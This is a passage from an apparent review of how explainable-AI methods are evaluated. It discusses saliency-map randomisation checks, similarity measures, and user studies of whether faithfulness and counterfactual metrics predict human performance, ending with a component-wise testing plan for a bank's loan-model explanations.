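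These results refute the claim that Guided BackProp never depends on the model. The method is still not safe to use on ordinary photographs, where a user could not tell a trained network's heatmap from an untrained one's. The evidence is also mostly example heatmaps. Yona and Greenfeld accept that explanations must depend on the model but suspect this requirement is too weak to show which of two methods is better.

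Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against ranking explanation methods by how much their heatmaps change. They prove that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on a common measure of image similarity. The measure depends on how two heatmaps vary together, and two unrelated patterns of noise do not vary together. A noisy method can therefore look more sensitive to the model than a clean one.

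Their other objection is that randomising only a network's top layers leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers pass on no information about the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it, whatever their weights. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry information past the randomised layers. In these cases a faithful explanation should stay partly the same, and the test penalises it for doing so.

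Binder and colleagues also found that Guided BackProp and several versions of LRP, which did badly on the randomisation check, clearly beat gradient methods on a test that covered up parts of the picture. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in this result. But their proof about noise doesn't depend on LRP, and their argument about lower layers applies to any faithful method.

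*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. The first averages heatmaps over 50 slightly altered copies of each picture, which removes much of the noise, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. This modestly reduced the advantage of gradient methods. On one network, the largest difference between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

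The second repair randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

The researchers measure complexity by how evenly a heatmap's scores are spread across a set of ranges. If complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the method scores 0.25. A positive score means the explanation became more disordered, which they expect from a faithful method. No method was consistently best across their four combinations of network and dataset.

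This avoids comparing two heatmaps directly, but the measure doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moves a bright patch from a bird to the sky without changing its brightness or size, the method scores zero even though the explanation has changed completely. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses this version alongside another test, which compares a heatmap for the class of interest with one for a different class. The second test can reveal that a method highlights the same pixels whichever class is being explained.

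The choice of similarity measure still matters in recent work. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image model's built-in heatmaps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that the scores are proportional. This suggests that the heatmaps barely changed, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Cosine similarity can be misleading when all the scores are positive and close together. For scores of (6, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 6), the cosine is 110/111, or 0.991, even though the most important patch has moved from first to last. The method would fail if an evaluator reported only the cosine but pass if they reported only the top patches.

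The randomisation check is therefore good at revealing that a method ignores the model, but it is a poor way to choose between methods that react to it. A failure is convincing if it persists when the evaluator randomises every layer, keeps the signs of the scores, uses several similarity measures, and chooses pictures where trained and untrained networks should rely on different parts of the image.

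### When two values are enough

A binary grade loses no information when the question has only two answers. For example, a set of features either guarantees the loan model's decision or doesn't, and a volunteer either picks the planted trigger from a list or doesn't. A binary grade is also enough when the evaluator only needs to decide whether to reject a method, for example because the method assigns importance to an input that a handwritten network ignores.

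Binary grades are much less suitable when the quality being measured comes in degrees, as overlap does, or when a failure could mean several things, as in a hint test. In the second case, graded levels of correctness can distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one. If the final decision must still be yes or no, the evaluator can record the full scores before applying a threshold.

Whichever test researchers use, they should publish the number of cases and a margin of error. A score of 15 out of 20 is 75%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. Each kind of grade also needs some information of its own:

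| Grade | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | Scores for a random point and for the centre of the picture |
| Overlap threshold | Mean overlap, and pass rates at several thresholds |
| Hint mention | How often hints changed the answer, how often answers change without a hint, and which text the judge read |
| Detection scoring | How the evaluator chose the inactive passages, and accuracy on active and inactive passages separately |
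| Randomisation check | The layers randomised, the pictures and the similarity measures used, and whether signs counted |

Young recommends that researchers who use a language model as a judge publish its full instructions, apply at least two judges to the same cases, and report the range of their results. A second judge need not cost much, since Claude Sonnet 4 graded all 10,276 of Young's cases for $48.99. Publishing the individual verdicts as well would let other researchers find disagreements that cancel out in the totals, and regrade the same explanations when better judges become available.

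## Checking whether good scores predict usefulness to people

A bank wants explanations of its loan model to help loan officers catch more wrongful refusals, and a faithfulness score is a proxy for that. To test the proxy, researchers make explanations that differ only in their score, give each version to a different group of people, and measure how well each group does the task. If people do better with higher-scoring explanations, the score is a useful proxy for that task.

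The bank could start with correct attributions for the stone-sorting machine and swap the colour and weight scores for some stones. One group would see no swaps, another would see swaps on 15% of the stones, and a third on 30%. The layout and the number of highlighted features would stay the same, so any difference in people's predictions would come from how correct the attributions were.

Most studies use an easier design. They score explanations from existing methods and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. But existing methods also differ in many other ways, which may explain why people do better with some than others.

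### Changing only the correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this in a controlled experiment with 200 people. Participants looked at wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers built each curve from random ups and downs, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random peaks and valleys were similar in size to the added one, so it was hard to tell by eye which one counted. A heatmap marked where to look but didn't show the class, so participants still had to work out from the highlighted part of the curve that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

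The AI was simulated and always followed the rule, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. They made the explanation less correct by sliding the highlight sideways. In the 85% group, for example, 85% of the highlight covered the peak or valley and the rest covered the curve beside it. The colours and general appearance of the heatmaps stayed the same. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

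| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The researchers had decided in advance that a drop of 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20, would be large enough to matter. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so the true effect could be large or zero. Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70%. It did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points.

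Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. But the four groups scored 19.0, 12.5, 4.4 and 2.5 points above guessing, which looks like a fairly steady decline until scores neared the guessing rate. People with 70% correct heatmaps were the group at 4.4 points, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The experiment is good evidence that correctness matters in the upper part of the range, but weak evidence that it stops mattering below 70%. An easier task might well separate the two lowest groups.

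The averages also don't show how widely scores varied between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

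Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps could name the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named it, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning the rule.

People's own ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% in the fully correct group, 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and the correlation was weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43).

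Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap is better or worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error. A real method might produce errors across the whole curve, which could be easier or harder for people to detect.

### Comparing existing methods

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 people judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar pictures from the training data. The researchers then scored the heatmaps by how well they matched the labelled object, using the pointing game and two measures of overlap.

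The scores were almost unrelated to people's accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday pictures, where the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on both kinds of picture, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Noise may be part of the reason. Only about two people saw each picture with each type of explanation, so the accuracy for each picture was very rough, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Participants could also recognise most everyday objects without help. Their accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 72.1% with heatmaps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier. If people hardly use a heatmap, its quality can't affect them much. All three quality scores also reward agreement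 with the labelled object, so the study is better evidence about plausibility than about faithfulness.

Forward simulation is a closer test of whether people understand the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmap methods with 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that how much the same methods helped varied widely between scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues' summary of the results, faithfulness scores had no clear link with how well people predicted the model, and on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful explanations.

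Completely unfaithful explanations did seem to do harm, even if the usual metrics can't predict which of several reasonable methods will help most. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that Colin and colleagues also tested heatmaps that had nothing to do with the AI. People who saw these were worse at predicting the AI than people who saw no explanation.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated heatmaps in three ways and got three different answers. The 166 participants each saw heatmaps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided BackProp. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Grad-CAM helped people most in judging how the classifier would perform. Guided BackProp had the best functional scores, although it failed the randomisation check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Some metrics were related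 to people's performance, but often in a counterintuitive way.

Of these three kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM covers a picture in soft patches of colour, LIME cuts out whole regions, and Guided BackProp mostly traces edges. People might do better with Grad-CAM just because a coloured patch is easy to read. Suppose that greater faithfulness raises people's accuracy by 5 points and a cluttered display lowers it by 8. A faithful but cluttered method would then score 3 points below a cleaner, less faithful one, and the study would find a negative correlation between faithfulness and accuracy even though faithfulness helps. Baer and colleagues add that the functional scores of the methods in such studies often differed only slightly, which makes any benefit hard to detect.

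Differences between pictures can mislead in the same way. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 900 heatmaps from 29 people. The ratings correlated at 0.61 with the insertion area and 0.44 with the deletion area. A good heatmap should have a high insertion area but a low deletion area, so the second correlation means that people tended to prefer heatmaps that did worse on the deletion test.

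The likely cause is how well the model recognised each picture. Both curves can climb to about 0.9 if the model's score for the intact picture is 0.9, but will usually stay low if that score is 0.3, whatever the heatmap looks like. Participants also gave heatmaps about one point more out of five when the model had classified the picture correctly. An easy picture can therefore raise both the rating and the areas under both curves. Researchers could avoid this by comparing different heatmaps of the same picture, or by dividing each curve by the model's score for the intact picture.

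### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations have metrics of their own. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven of them with ratings from 167 people:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance to the five nearest training examples |
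| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The probability that one model gives the new class, multiplied by the probability that a second model gives it |
| Trust score | The distance to the nearest other class, divided by the distance to the new class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features, as measured by SHAP, belongs to features that change |

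The 85 explanations came from models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, predict heart disease, and sort people by level of obesity. About 24 people rated each explanation by answering five questions about whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers tended to correlate, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

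Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a significant correlation with that average, at 0.31. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1. The correlations also varied by subject. Several metrics, including sparsity and proximity, had negative correlations with some of the ratings for mushrooms, from −0.38 to −0.64. Diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations with some of the ratings for obesity, from 0.37 to 0.52. No correlations were significant for heart disease.

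Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity, but this depends on how they coded the answers. On their questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. The paper doesn't mention reversing this scale, and if they didn't, people's preferences were the opposite of the ones described. The main finding stands either way, because reversing the scale changes only the sign of the correlations, not their strength.

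The researchers also tried to predict the ratings using each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. Most of these models did worse than always guessing the average rating. The best model for satisfaction with the heart disease explanations used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation in ratings. Some of that success may be luck, because it was the best of 127 attempts on just 25 explanations.

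The study could reliably detect only strong relationships. With 25 or 30 explanations per subject, it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5 or more, and it would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. That is reasonable, but the study could also have missed correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

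Two other features of the study would make real relationships look weaker. Raters often disagreed, and even the averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. When a metric is exact but the ratings are noisy,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

so with a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35. And all the explanations came from one method, which deliberately looks for counterfactuals close to the original case and typical of the new class. This probably narrowed the range of several metrics, and a narrow range lowers correlations.

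The study also tests 126 correlations (seven metrics, six ratings and three subjects), so about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. It is therefore good evidence that none of these metrics can replace people's ratings across different subjects. It doesn't show that the metrics are unrelated to what people value, and it didn't test whether the higher-rated explanations helped people do anything better.

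### From simplified tasks to real decisions

Simplified tasks are stand-ins too, and a method that helps people predict a model's output may not help them make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* by using the same two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and a decision task.

A simulated AI classified photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates of food, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with each kind of explanation in turn.

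| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

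The simplified task's results did not suggest that showing similar plates would help people resist the AI's mistakes. People's preferences in that task were also the opposite of their preferences in the decision task. In the decision task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they made more errors with them when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. Someone who has to predict what the AI will do must study the explanation, while someone making a decision can accept the recommendation without reading it. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, so they may have stopped checking them in the decision task. A follow-up fits this account: 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions, which probably made them study the explanations, and eight preferred the similar plates.

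The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but a comparison of two explanations can't show how often simplified tasks mislead. The two tasks also differed in other ways. For example, people who predicted the AI's answers were told the true fat content, while those who made decisions were not. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either task. The gap appeared only in cases where the AI was wrong. A bank should therefore include plenty of model errors in its tests with loan officers and report the results for those cases separately.

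In the decision task, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% when they also had explanations. Other studies have usually found a smaller benefit from explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people classified something. To put the results on one scale, he divided the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the standard deviation of people's scores.

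People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did better than people with the advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those effects equal 5.2 and 0.9 points.

Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. By kind of explanation, the estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could easily explain these differences.

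An effect this small makes functional metrics very hard to validate on real decisions. Detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would take about 1,940 people per group, according to the formula used to plan the stone-sorting test. The difference between two explanation methods may be even smaller. A study with 50 or 100 people per group will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if the metric's ranking of the methods is correct.

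The meta-analysis doesn't test simplified tasks directly, because Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output. He also couldn't check whether more accurate explanations helped more, since most studies didn't report how accurate theirs were. The average of 0.09 could come from explanations that all help a little, or from a mix of faithful ones that help and unfaithful ones that do harm.

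### When a method is built to score well

Developers who optimise a method for a metric may improve the score without making explanations more useful. Extremal Perturbation, the second heatmap method in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, searches for a set of pixels of a given size that keeps the model's score for its answer as high as possible, which is nearly the same as optimising for sufficiency. On everyday pictures, people who saw these heatmaps were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence score. On dog breeds, they were right 56.7% of the time, significantly less than the 61.7% for people without a heatmap.

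Something similar may happen with counterfactuals. Liedeker and colleagues cite work by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned more from the counterfactuals closest to the original case than from ones designed to resemble real data. A developer who optimised for resemblance to real data would have favoured the less helpful kind. Song and colleagues raised the ROAR scores of most heatmaps just by blurring them, which added no information about the model.

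These examples are suggestive, but none isolates the effect of optimisation. A direct test would tune one method towards a metric in several stages and give people the explanations from each stage. If the score kept rising after people's performance had levelled off or begun to fall, developers would know where to stop.

### Explaining the weak correlations

Better metrics alone would not solve the problem, although poor ones, such as the pointing game, contribute to it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the heatmaps' correctness was known exactly, yet more than half of the people given perfect heatmaps still failed to predict the AI reliably.

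The human measures also have faults, any of which can make a good metric look useless. Ratings reflect what people like, people can succeed without the explanation when the pictures show familiar objects, and small samples make modest effects hard to detect.

Another possibility is that heatmaps are a poor way to convey even correct information, because they show which parts of an input affected a model's output but not what about those parts mattered. An early experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used models for which the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more. Fifty people tried to identify that concept from heatmaps and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. *How explainable AI affects human performance* similarly concludes that other kinds of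 explanation usually outperform heatmaps.

Faithful explanations can also be useful when ordinary users gain nothing from seeing them. The developers of the horse classifier could use a faithful heatmap to discover that the classifier relied on a source tag, remove the tag from the training pictures and train a better model. Everyone who used the new classifier would benefit without seeing the heatmap. The right measure for this purpose is how many faults developers find and fix, and a test with volunteers on a website provides little information about that.

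There is little evidence that experts get this benefit. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, people could not use attributions to identify defective models. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time and the six who used similar pictures were right 77% of the time. The groups are far too small to settle the question, but their results don't suggest that expertise makes heatmaps much more useful. Faithful heatmaps may be most useful as input to other programs, such as the automated analysis that detected the neural network's reliance on padding in aeroplane pictures.

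It makes most sense to treat faithfulness as a requirement and test usefulness separately. An unfaithful explanation that improves people's decisions in a trial may do so only because the trial contained few of the cases where it misleads them. A faithful one may still need a better display before anyone can use it.

### Testing the parts separately

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose an evaluation plan that divides an explanation system into three parts: the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the display that presents it, and the process through which people receive it and ask for more. A user study of the whole system can't show which part failed. They call an incorrect explanation dangerous if people find it effective, and a correct one wasted effort if people can't use it.

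Their model is software testing. Programmers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally whether the program meets its users' needs. A bank could do the same with explanations of its loan model:

1. Compare the algorithm's attributions with exact values on a small model, and run removal tests on the real one.
2. Give volunteers explanations already known to be correct, in two different layouts, and see which layout helps them predict the model.
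3. Have loan officers use the finished system on contested refusals, including many in which the model is wrong.

If the algorithm passed its tests but the officers do badly, the bank knows to look at the display or at how the explanations fit into the officers' work, and doesn't have to start again with a new algorithm. Baer and colleagues' experiment in effect tested a display, because the explanations in one group were perfect by design.

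Sokol and Vogt also want to spare researchers unnecessary user studies. But they go too far when they argue that a new algorithm for an established kind of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs only technical tests because other researchers have already tested that kind of explanation on people. Haag's estimate for counterfactuals was close to zero, and the ratings collected by Liedeker and colleagues followed different patterns for mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that the results of user studies may not carry over from one use to another.

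A bank can probably rely on its earlier study in a narrower case, where it replaces its explanation algorithm with a more faithful one but keeps the same display, officers and kind of decision. It should still check that the new explanations are about as long and complex as the old ones, because a change in either could affect the officers as much as the improvement in faithfulness.
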